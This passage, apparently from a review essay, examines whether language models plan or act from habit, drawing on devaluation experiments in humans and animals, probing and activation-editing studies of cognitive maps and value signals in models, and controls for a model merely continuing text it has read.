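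The experiment changed what an action achieved but not the value of the outcome, since the user still wanted a meeting time. A devaluation test would leave the tools working but make their results useless. For example, after training an agent to look up meeting rooms, an experimenter could move all meetings online and see whether the agent still looked for rooms.

The agents also received feedback after every call, so a model-free learner would eventually leave a failing group too. Switching is therefore not evidence of goal-directed control. Persistence does not show that training produced a habit either, because the weights stayed the same throughout and the agents may have been continuing a pattern in their context. The prompt's wording also mattered. In two other settings, Ye described the tool groups either as competing providers or as parts of one service. In 53 of 64 matched pairs,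 agents called fewer groups per turn with the competing description, so repetition alone did not determine their routines.

Agents can also get stuck when the task doesn't change. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. It often repeated the same sequence of moves and ran out of attempts. The agent looped less often when its observations contained moderate random errors, perhaps because the errors made the text in its context less repetitive. The value of opening the puzzle never changed, so the loops don't show that the agent was indifferent to the outcome.

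### Long training does not reliably produce habits in people

Human experiments are not a secure benchmark for devaluation tests on language models. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits through long training. They knew of only one published experiment in which people became less sensitive to devaluation with more practice.

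In the first attempt, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks by pressing a foot pedal when a signal appeared. One group had two training trials with each signal, and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks. On average, the students reduced their responses to that wrist's signal by 74%, but to the other signal by only 2%. The difference between the two training groups was not statistically significant.

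A second experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noise and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 training trials per signal. Participants again reduced their unnecessary responses, by 79% on average, and the group with the most training was no less sensitive to devaluation than the group with the least. The other three attempts also failed to reduce this sensitivity through extra training. One used pictures of coins as rewards and compared 32 with 160 repetitions, and the other two repeated the earlier successful experiment, in which people had earned snacks.

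Practice may still affect habits despite these failures. In the shock experiment, the statistical evidence against an effect was weak, and the students could have ignored one side of the screen after the announcement. The noise experiment prevented that strategy, but its results were close to the usual threshold for significance and showed no steady trend across the three groups. More training might also have changed the results.

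Later experiments have had some success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who trained longer on a game-like phone app became less sensitive to devaluation. However, more engaged participants were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had received more training and rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produced inflexible responses in about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants from one experiment and about 30% from another. They had not yet checked whether the task agrees with other measures of habit.

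*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a test that breaks the link between action and outcome by making responses prevent the reward. This test also failed to reveal habits in people.

A language model that stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training would therefore behave much like the people in most of these experiments. If a model became insensitive, researchers would need further tests before calling its behavior a habit, because incomplete learning, exploration or too few subjects can also make behavior look insensitive, as Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*.

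Watson and colleagues point out that animals gradually stop responding when the food no longer comes, so the result can depend on how much of the test the researchers analyze. A language model's responses need not fade in this way, because an experimenter can keep its weights fixed and begin every test choice from the same context.

According to Watson and colleagues, animals do not form habits when they train on more than one response-outcome pair. Schulz and Scheuber's test of which response earns which outcome requires at least two pairs. If language models resemble rats in this respect, the test's design could prevent the habits it is meant to detect.

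Averages can also hide habits in individuals. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment in which about two-thirds of the participants responded roughly equally for valued and devalued food, although the group appeared goal-directed. DeepSeek's runs in Ye's test split similarly, with some staying on the working tools and others hardly using them. Researchers who test devaluation in language models should therefore report each trained copy's choices as well as the average.

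## What internal measurements add to the behavioral results

An agent that repeats a failing routine may lack the information that another option is better, or it may have that information and not use it. A model that finds a new route may have planned it when asked or worked out most of it earlier. Behavior alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers examine the numbers a network computes between reading its prompt and answering.

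Some studies use probes, such as those that recovered the grid agent's representation of its surroundings from its internal activity. In a causal intervention, researchers change that activity and check whether the network's answers change as their explanation predicts.

A transformer turns each word or symbol into a list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. Researchers can therefore probe or change the numbers for one word or symbol at one layer.

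### Random walks and shortest paths

The Manhattan taxi networks recovered from detours much better when trained on random walks than on shortest routes. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in small grids and looked for its cause inside the networks.

They trained three networks with the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. The places in each 4-by-4 grid had arbitrary two-letter names that changed between grids, so a network had to work out each layout from the context. The first network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps, written as place names and compass directions. The second read a walk that visited each of the 16 places once, then had to give the shortest path between two of them. The third was a copy of the second, trained further on the same task with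 random walks of 10 to 50 steps as context.

The random-walk network predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5-by-5 grids, which were larger than any in training. The second network was perfect on its own task but found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge of a 5-by-5 grid to the other. It also failed completely when the context walk had a different length. The third scored above 97% with walks of 10 to 50 steps and averaged 42.2% on the larger grids.

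The third network's scores don't show whether it turned each walk into a map or kept going back to the written directions. To find out, the researchers erased the activity for all earlier direction words, such as "EAST", at the input to one layer at a time. A network that has already converted the directions into positions should no longer need them.

The random-walk network had to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. Its accuracy was near zero when the researchers erased the directions in the early layers, but 100% when they erased them at layer 8 or later. At about the same depth, a probe could account for 93% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Both shortest-path networks recovered only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, and they depended on the directions through all 12 layers. The third network had therefore become more flexible without forming a map that could replace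 the directions.

The measurements also help explain a dip in the random-walk network's scores. Its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps of context, 71% after about 11, and more than 96% after 30. With little context, the network tended to reverse its last move, which is always legal, and parts of its first layer attended to the previous place. Its perfect early score probably came from reversing moves, and its later scores from the map.

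The random-walk network formed a better map than the shortest-path networks, which had practiced reaching goals. But the networks also differed in what they had to predict. The random-walk network learned to predict the walk itself, while the shortest-path networks learned to predict only the final path, because the researchers excluded the context walk from the training signal. A network trained to predict both might form a good map too. The random-walk network never had to reach a goal, so the experiment does not show that its map made it a better planner.

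In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a small transformer that read a record of exploration in an unfamiliar maze and then had to choose the best move toward a goal from a given place. In 5-by-5 grids, it took shortcuts in more than 60% of test simulations, often through places missing from the record, compared with 2% for a random policy. These grids differed only in how the places looked and where the goal was, so the network could have learned their shared geometry in training.

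Tolman would have counted such shortcuts as evidence of a cognitive map, but they don't show when the network worked out the route. Fang and Rajan found that the network's method matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. The network stored intermediate results while reading the record and retrieved them when it had to choose, so it did part of the computation before the choice, like a learner that replays old experience between trips.

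### How models connect Alice, Beth and Carol

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied when a language model combines separate facts. They tested 11 open models with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. Each prompt contained two relationships among three people or things, and the model had to infer another relationship that followed from them. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

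Suppose a model reads that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. It could work out Carol's place in the whole family while reading, or store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it. Both methods give the right answer, so Qin and colleagues used what they call a mosaic experiment, which mixes activity from two prompts:

1. The model reads "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and the researchers record its activity. Carol is Alice's granddaughter.
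2. The model reads "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and they record its activity again. Carol is now Alice's sister.
3. In the first recording, they replace the activity for the final words, "has daughter Carol", with the activity for the same words in the second.
4. They hold this mixture fixed and ask how Alice and Carol are related.

If the model had inferred Carol's place in the family while reading, the transplanted activity would lead it to answer that she is Alice's sister, but if it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol, it would still answer that she is Alice's granddaughter. The answers generally fit the second prediction, and the researchers found similar patterns across settings and models. They conclude that the models mainly store pairwise links and combine them when a question requires it, instead of placing everyone in one global coordinate system.

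The exceptions were mostly in family trees, where some answers moved toward the relationship in the other prompt and sometimes closely matched it. In these cases, the models seem to have combined some of the links while reading. Qin and colleagues don't know why this happened only for some questions.

The main pattern resembles the planner's in the six-room maze more than the successor learner's. But these models only had to chain two links and had no competing routes to compare.

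Other mosaics tested how the models attach names to the structure. The researchers took the activity for "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, Eve and Fiona and put it in place of the activity for the first mention of Beth. The models then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, not as Daisy's daughter. Eve had taken over Beth's role in the family. The activity for a person was roughly a sum:

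activity for a person ≈ pattern for the name + pattern for the role

If the same name appears in two roles, subtracting the model's internal activity for the name in one role from its activity in the other cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. The researchers added this difference to the activity for one person in another family and subtracted it from the activity for a second person. In most settings and models, the model then answered as if the two people had swapped places.

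Qin and colleagues also edited the information a model had stored. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model has to find Beth's role from her name, move to her mother's role, and find the name attached to it. The researchers identified a small part of the stored information that supplies names for roles, and replaced Alice's entries with Daisy's. The model then named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. The researchers had predicted this mismatch, because the model doesn't need to retrieve Alice's name to say who her daughter is.

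### Whether to call it a cognitive map

Qin and colleagues describe this organization as analogous to a cognitive map. It fits the broad definition because the models inferred relationships that the prompt did not state, including some among random strings that had no family relationships in the training text. The interventions also show that the representation affects the answers, which correct answers alone could not establish.

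The name "cognitive map" is misleading if it suggests a layout with distances and directions. An animal can find a detour through known corridors using only a list of links between places. Tolman's test with a fan of new paths requires some information about direction, because the animal must head toward food across ground it has never crossed. Qin and colleagues found little evidence of a shared coordinate system, but the random-walk network of Baumgartner and colleagues had one for its small grids.

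The false memories show another difference from a paper map, where the line between Alice and Beth is the same from either end. After the edit, the model's answers could not all be true of one family, which shows that the model retrieves the two directions of a relationship partly through separate entries. This does not disqualify the representation as a map, since the researchers caused the contradiction.

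The term "cognitive map" is therefore reasonable for these results if it means a usable set of connections. The results don't show how well a model can search a larger set, because each prompt contained only two links and stated both. In CogEval, GPT-4 failed mainly when it had to compare routes through many links.

### Prediction errors inside Llama

In an earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for learning signals instead of maps. They gave Llama 3 70B a version of the two-step task without random transitions. A choice of left or right led to one of two states, and a second choice led to a reward. The model played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs and often learned the best choices.

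Q-learning fit the model's choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards or one that repeated past actions. But the researchers did not compare Q-learning with a planner, which could also learn to choose well in this task. The behavior therefore did not show whether the model used Q-learning or planning, or whether anything inside it resembled the prediction error that drives Q-learning.

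They searched for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe another network's activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. One feature's activity correlated at 0.58 with the prediction errors of a simulated Q-learner. Switching this feature off made the model earn less and choose less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature with the weakest correlation did not make the model's choices less like a Q-learner's.

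In another task, Llama read a random walk through a graph of three five-node clusters. The best-matching features correlated more strongly with a successor representation (0.62) than with a table of single transitions (0.49). This seems to conflict with the pairwise links that Qin and colleagues found, but their models read explicit statements of each relationship, while Llama read a long sequence of visited nodes. A network might also develop features that resemble a successor representation by blending its representation of each node with those of nodes mentioned nearby, without using a successor representation to choose actions.

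Switching off the feature that best matched the learning signal for the successor representation lowered Llama's next-node prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Because about four next nodes were equally likely, 24.3% is close to the best possible score. The feature therefore contributed to the prediction, but Llama still made many correct predictions without it.

These 2024 results come from one model, and the researchers trained separate autoencoders for each task. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) later reported related signals in several open models working on math and other problems. A probe using less than 1% of the numbers in a layer could estimate whether a model would answer correctly, and other probes tracked sudden changes in its chance of success. When the researchers set the most informative 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter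 Qwen model, its score on a math test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting a random 1% to zero had little effect.

Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary, partly because the numbers they removed may simply have been unusually large. They did not repeat the two-step task, and their "value" is the chance of solving a problem, so the study does not confirm that models learn action values from rewards in the prompt.

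### Information that a model has but does not use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" if it helps cause the model's response to a given context and "inert" if it does not.

In a task from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a random walk through a hidden layout whose places have ordinary, unrelated words as names. As the walk continues, the model's activity for neighboring words becomes more similar, until it reflects the layout. Lepori and colleagues repeated this with four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 places.

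The models could continue the walk when it appeared at the start of their own response. When the same walk was in the user's message, they often failed to name a valid next place, although their internal activity reflected the layout about equally well in both cases. In a harder test, the models saw the walk, then examples of a rule such as "move two places down", and had to apply the rule to a new place. They did best on the 4-by-4 grid, with about 40% correct. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of the walk, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty learning the rule does not fully explain the failures.

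Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned layouts were largely inert. They inferred this from the models' poor answers and from a weaker trace of the layout in the internal activity for the examples, but they did not erase or edit the layout. The models may therefore have used part of it, or failed to carry it from the walk to the later question.

A model may also score low simply because it doesn't answer in the required form. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about relative positions. A probe accounted for about as much of the variation in these positions in Llama-3-8B (38%) as in Qwen2.5-7B (37%), but Qwen answered 49% of the English questions correctly and Llama only 4%. Llama's score is so far below chance that the form of its answers was probably the problem.

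An and colleagues found that spatial information could affect answers but was fragmented across tasks and faded in the final layers. In the grid agent that Arghal and colleagues studied, layout information was also clearest in the middle layers. The last layers may already have turned the information into a choice, so fading alone does not show that a model did not use it.

### Knowing the better move and choosing another

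*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe could recover about each action's value with the action an agent chose. In one task, the agent had 24 steps to reach a goal in a 5-by-5 grid. It saw only the four neighboring squares but kept a record of squares it had seen. In the other, WebShop, it searched a simulated online store for a product that matched a request.

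The agents often alternated between the same actions. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 81.2% of its grid runs and reached the goal in 12.6%. Its behavior could not show whether it had lost track of the grid, misjudged its options or failed to act on a correct judgment.

In the grid, the researchers defined a move's value by the number of steps that would remain to the goal, treating unseen squares as open. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product from 40 sampled continuations. They then trained probes to rank the actions. The table shows how often the probe ranked the better action first while the agent chose a worse one. It also shows the success rate in the grid and the average reward in WebShop (from 0 to 1) before and after an intervention that used the probe's ranking to steer the agent.

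| Task | Model | Probe right, agent wrong | Result without steering | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The opposite mismatch, where the agent was right and the probe was wrong, occurred in at most 1.8% of grid decisions and 8.3% to 12.7% of WebShop decisions. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can represent the value of a better action without reliably using it.

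However, the probe was trained on correct rankings, so it may have produced some of its rankings by combining information about the goal and nearby obstacles that the agent never combined. Luo and colleagues partly address this by showing that the probe also ranked moves correctly when the agent had to go around a known obstacle and the straight-line direction was misleading.

Their interventions give a further reason for caution, because they show that the activity from which a probe can read value does not necessarily determine the agent's choice. Changing the agent's activity along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on its choices. The researchers had more success with a direction they learned by comparing the agent's activity when its options had different values, for example when a square was blocked or free. This worked best in the later layers and produced the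 improvements in the table.

The grid improvements are also based on only 100 maps, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain is six more successes. The steering system replaced moves into walls or known obstacles with the best valid move according to the probe. If the unsteered agents did not have this safeguard, it may account for part of the gain.

Arghal and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B but traced many of its mistakes to an inaccurate internal picture of the grid. Luo and colleagues used smaller grids, in which a probe could recover the known squares very accurately. The model may therefore make mistakes for different reasons, depending on the grid's size and how much of it the model can see.

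Changing a model's internal activity can alter its behavior even if the model does not normally rely on that activity. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* tested a model in an 11-by-11 maze where a forced gust of wind carried it to a reward or a punishment, sometimes after an announcement. The researchers found a direction in Qwen3-4B's activity that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Pushing the activity along this direction changed 3.8% of actions, while pushing it in unrelated directions changed at most 1%. But removing the direction barely reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303 on the study's scale. This suggests that the model did not depend much on the direction at the place tested.

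Removing outcome directions at three depths reduced the effect of the announcements by 2% before reinforcement learning in the maze and by 19% afterward. Reinforcement learning may therefore make a model rely more on a value signal it already has, though the comparison involved only one training run.

### Closed models and written reasoning

These measurements require access to a model's internal activity, and the makers of the leading commercial systems do not give outsiders this access. The largest models in the studies above have about 70 billion parameters, and the map and value experiments with the most detailed results used much smaller ones.

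Lepori and colleagues had to rely on answers when they tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025. The models had some success with rules on a line but almost none on grids. The two Gemini models solved the problems when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they understood the rules. When asked to describe the layout behind a random walk, they often recognized it as a grid of the right size, but this does not show whether they knew where each word belonged.

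Written reasoning makes internal measurements harder to interpret, even in open models. Qin and colleagues examined activity from the original prompt, but each sentence a reasoning model writes adds activity it can use later. They suggest a model could revise its map as it reasons, so a probe applied only to the prompt could miss the version that determines the answer.

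## Whether behavioral signatures can identify model-based control

Claims that a leading commercial model plans are based mostly on its choices. The usual argument is that the model makes the choices a planner would make, so it plans. This works only if learners that don't plan would rarely make the same choices. Arguing that a model can't plan because it doesn't make these choices works only if planners would rarely fail to make them.

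Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a planner passes / chance that a non-planner passes)

Suppose a planner passes a revaluation test 90% of the time and a plain model-free learner passes 10% of the time. If those are the only two possibilities, a pass multiplies the odds of planning by nine. But a non-planner could also be a successor learner, a learner that replays old experience, or a model that picks up a simple rule from the prompt. If non-planners overall pass 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

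### A planner's choices after model-free training

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network without any model of the task, and it made the choices a planner would make. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. Their training method was model-free and made an action more likely when it brought more reward than expected.

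The network performed a version of the two-step task. Each first choice led to its usual second state 75% of the time. One of the second states gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the researchers randomly set which state was better at the start of each ten-trial episode. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs, so it could learn within an episode which state was better.

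After training the network, Wang and colleagues froze its weights and let it play new episodes. Its tendency to repeat a first choice matched the planner's pattern, including a switch after a rare transition led to reward. With the weights fixed, the training method could not have produced these trial-to-trial adjustments. The network had learned a second learning procedure that ran in its activity. When the researchers withheld the reward from its inputs, it performed at chance.

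Another experiment in the paper shows how far the two procedures can differ. The network chose between two slot machines whose odds changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Even with its weights frozen, it relied more on recent results when the odds changed quickly.

How a system was trained and how it now chooses are separate questions. "Model-free" is a fair description of many methods that adjust a language model's weights by reward, but the trained model does not necessarily choose by looking up stored values. Conversely, Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning agent, learns a model of its surroundings and practices on imagined experience from that model, but when it acts, a separate network picks the action directly, without looking ahead.

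Wang and colleagues did not establish that their network looked ahead either. They acknowledge other interpretations and cite Akam and colleagues, who showed that a fixed response to the last result can look like planning. Such a response works especially well in this version of the task because both states are equally likely to be the better one at first, and a single reward in one state raises its probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. The transitions also stayed the same in every episode, so training could have stored the right response to each result in the weights.

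### Planners that ignore a spoiled reward

Inferring a habit from a failed test is also unreliable. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023, *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*) simulated the devaluation experiment with agents that had no habits and no stored action values. The agents chose every action by working out its consequences, but they assumed that different rules might apply in different situations. They used cues, such as whether a lever was present, to infer which situation they were in.

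The agents first learned that pressing a lever brought a pellet and that eating the pellet brought pleasure. Then, with the lever absent, some of them learned that eating a pellet led to illness, while control agents experienced illness without the pellet. After 30 lever trials, the agents that had learned to link the pellet with illness pressed the lever much less than the controls. After 60, the difference was no longer statistically significant. These agents could not form habits, although psychologists usually explain this pattern as long training turning the action into a habit.

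Longer training had an effect because it made the illness more surprising. After many pleasant pellets, an agent was more likely to infer that it had entered a new situation and to associate the illness only with that situation. When the lever came back, the agent inferred that it was in the old situation again, where pellets were still pleasant. Its planning was correct but relied on the wrong set of facts, so it pressed the lever.

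The same agents refused a simulated pellet offered without a lever, because the lever's absence resembled the situation in which pellets caused illness. Experimenters use this consumption test to check that devaluation has worked. An animal that refuses the food but keeps pressing the lever for it normally counts as a clear case of habit.

This account does not explain every finding about habits. Garrett and colleagues point out that experimenters sometimes devalue food by letting the animal eat its fill. The animal is then still full during the lever test, which should discourage pressing even if it has sorted its experiences into separate situations. The account also has trouble explaining why animals keep pressing after food stops depending on the lever. If an animal inferred a new situation, it would have no reason to expect the lever to work there. The researchers think the brain probably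 uses simpler methods alongside planning.

A language model could make a similar mistake if the phases of an experiment differ in format. Suppose researchers train a model to press buttons for silver coins in a game, then teach it from news articles that silver coins are worthless. A model that plans might treat the articles as irrelevant to the game and keep pressing. Before calling this a habit, the researchers would have to check what value the model assigns to silver coins inside the game. Asking in a separate conversation would have the same weakness as the consumption test. The devaluation experiment that Schulz and Scheuber propose also has this problem, because it changes the outcome's value in a separate phase.

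Some agents built with a model of the world have failed revaluation tests. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), based on experiments with animals and people. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) improved it. An agent first learns to reach two goals, one worth 4 points and the other worth 2. The researchers then lower the better goal's reward to 1 and confine the agent to a small area around that goal. Finally, they test whether the agent heads for the other goal when it starts outside that area.

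This is a reward revaluation test, which even an agent that learns a successor representation should pass. The 2020 study found that MuZero, which searches ahead with a learned model, adapted poorly. The 2022 study found the same for PlaNet, which also searches ahead when choosing actions, and for a later version of Dreamer.

Wan and colleagues traced part of the problem to how these agents learn their models from a store of past experience. If the store still contains visits from before the change, the model keeps relearning the old reward. If the researchers empty the store, the model trains only on the small area around the changed goal, and its predictions for other places get worse. An agent can therefore look ahead at every step and still choose badly because its model is out of date or damaged. A modified version of Dyna with a simpler, linear model did adapt, so learning a model does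 not always cause this failure.

### Habits that store no values

So far the argument has assumed that an agent that isn't planning must be using stored values. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig questioned this in *Habits without values* (2019). In their computational model, a habit grows because the animal repeats an action, whatever the action brings. In a simple form, the strength H of the habit of taking action a in situation s changes as follows:

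H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [taken(a) − H(s, a)]

Here "taken" is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action. The rule does not contain a reward, so pressing strengthens the habit equally whether or not it brings food. With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength of the pressing habit rises from 0 to 0.65 after ten presses in a row and to 0.96 after 30.

Animals end up with mostly useful habits because a goal-directed system chooses rewarding actions, and a separate habit system learns to repeat whatever the animal does often. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* with a simulation in which action A paid off half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, they swapped the payoffs. The goal-directed system soon began to favor B, but the habit system continued to favor A until the agent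 had been choosing B consistently.

Miller and colleagues suggest placing model-free learning with model-based learning in the goal-directed system, because both choose actions by their expected value. On this view, habits do not come from model-free learning. As evidence, they cite brain studies in which the two kinds of learning involve largely the same regions, whereas habits and goal-directed actions depend on different ones. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* also argues that model-free learning describes habits poorly, because it is driven by the value of outcomes and habits are not.

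The idea goes back to Thorndike. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, he proposed a "law of exercise", by which people tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward, in addition to his better-known law about reward. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* provides some recent support in people, reporting that in the model that best explained its participants' habits, only repetition strengthened them.

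The distinction matters for language models because their training includes both processes. When a model learns to imitate text, an action becomes more likely because it appears in the text, even if it achieved nothing. When a model trains on rewards, an action becomes more likely because it was rewarded. Repetition in the context may also make an action more likely, as in the agents that kept calling the same failing tools. Any of these could cause a model to continue with a useless action, but only reward training resembles model-free learning.

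The two-step task can partly separate a general tendency to repeat choices from planning. This tendency raises the chance of boarding the same ship again after all four kinds of trip. In the regression described earlier, it raises the baseline b0 and leaves the planning score b3 unchanged, so a report that gives only b3 would not show it.

A single choice can also combine planning with stored values. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* provides evidence from a three-step task that people look ahead for some steps and then use stored values for the rest.

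The result of a test then depends on how far away the change is. Suppose such a learner starts in room 3 of the six-room maze and finds 100 dollars in room 5. It raises the stored value of room 3 to 100, but the value of room 1 is still 10. Back in the lobby, it must choose between room 1, which leads to room 3, and room 2, which leads to 50 dollars. If it looks one move ahead, it uses the old value of 10 for room 1 and chooses room 2. If it looks two moves ahead, it reaches room 3, uses the new value of 100 and chooses room 1. An experimenter who saw only the choices might call the first learner habitual and the second a planner, although they differ by a single step of search.

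### Whether the tests agree with each other

If two-step scores and devaluation tests measure the same ability, people who score high on one should also do well on the other. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 90 people recruited online. Participants played two versions of the two-step task side by side, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the experimenters announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would earn nothing.

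Participants then made 20 more decisions without seeing any results. A person who acted on the announcement would stop paying to play for the worthless coins. The researchers subtracted the number of responses for worthless coins from the number for valuable ones, which gave most people a score between 0 and 10. A participant whose model-based score was one standard deviation higher had a difference in responses about 1.3 points higher. The model-free score had no detectable relationship with the difference in responses.

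When participants could pick up coins freely for four seconds, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. This preference did not predict who would keep playing for the worthless coins, so the people who did had not simply missed the announcement.

However, a colored border showed which coin each game paid, so participants could have avoided the worthless game without using anything they had learned from their choices. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 95 people, using a single game in which one of the second-stage states paid gold and the other paid silver. To avoid the worthless coins, participants had to know which first choice usually led to which state. The model-based score again predicted sensitivity to devaluation, and the model-free score again did not.

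These results support using the two-step task to measure goal-directed control in people. They fit less well with the idea that model-free learning produces habits, which implies that people with higher model-free scores should be less sensitive to devaluation. No such relationship was detected, though one may still exist, and Miller's account does not predict one. Agreement between the two tests also can't show that people were looking ahead, because a successor learner could do well on both.

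Nobody appears to have checked whether the tests agree in any language model. CogBench gave the two-step task to 35 models, but no devaluation results exist for models trained by reward, so there is nothing to compare the scores with. If researchers found a correlation, they would have to rule out general ability as its cause. Larger models had higher planning scores in CogBench, and they may also be better at following an announcement about coins. Gillan and colleagues had a similar problem, so they counted how often each participant had failed a quiz on the instructions, and found that these failures did not explain their result.

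### When the test subject has read the textbook

A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of rats that keep pressing a lever for spoiled food, and of how people respond in many psychological experiments. Schulz and Scheuber therefore ask whether a model's response might continue such text. They call this the extrapolation explanation and propose two controls for it.

When the supposed cause is text in the context, researchers show the same text to other language models, from different developers, and describe what the experiment will measure. They ask these models to predict the result for a person who has read the text and for a language model that has read it. If the models correctly predict the direction and size of the change, the experiment cannot distinguish a real change of state from a continuation of text.

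When the supposed cause is training, the forecasting models have no such text to read, so Schulz and Scheuber use a "told copy", which reads the training examples or a description of them but isn't trained on them. It is like the untrained copy in their proposed devaluation experiment.

| Control | Used for | Text remains a possible explanation if | Evidence against text as the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
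| Forecast | Changes caused by text in the context | Other models predict the change and its size | They miss a change that recurs in repeated runs |
| Told copy | Changes caused by training the weights | The copy that only read about the training changes too | The copy doesn't change, although it can use such a description in another task |

They tried the forecast on a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the low-anxiety range when it saw only the questions, and in the high-anxiety range when it first read about a traumatic event such as a car accident. Adding a relaxation text after the trauma story brought the score partway down. Ben-Zion and colleagues interpreted this drop as an effect of the relaxation exercise.

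Three models from other developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, predicted both the rise and the fall, including their approximate size, for a person reading the texts. They did not predict the score for each text. All three reported no familiarity with the study, but it could still have appeared in their training data. The results are thus what one would expect both from a model that continues the text plausibly and from a model with something like anxiety, so a successful forecast does not show that the state is absent.

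Two results did not match the forecasts. In the original study, a vacuum-cleaner manual had also lowered GPT-4's score, but it did not when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to examine that model's internals, not as evidence of a state, because a forecast can fail for many reasons.

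A review covered 43 studies that had described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had used either a forecast or a told copy as a control. Two language models rated the studies, and no person has checked their ratings. The review did not cover maze or planning tests as a group, so it shows that these controls are rare in a neighboring field, but not that results on planning come from text.

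The extrapolation explanation is less convincing for a newly invented maze than for a questionnaire. No textbook contains the connections between the maze's rooms, so a model has to use the prompt to find the right door. A correct forecast of the model's choice would also be hard to interpret, because the forecasting model could have solved the maze itself by planning from the same prompt.

Forecasts are more useful when the expected result is a well-known mistake. For example, a model that keeps working for a worthless coin after long training reproduces a famous finding. If other models predict this from a description of the experiment, the result is weak evidence that training created a habit. The same caution applies when a language model shows the human mixture of strategies in the two-step task, because many published papers describe that mixture.

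A told copy has a different weakness. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models often use a fact in the context more flexibly than one in their weights, so the copy may respond differently for reasons unrelated to habit. Schulz and Scheuber accept that a told copy's failure to change is weaker evidence than a missed forecast. A more direct control is to give the model the same input twice and alter its internal activity in one case, so that the text cannot explain any difference between the two answers.

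### What broad competence requires

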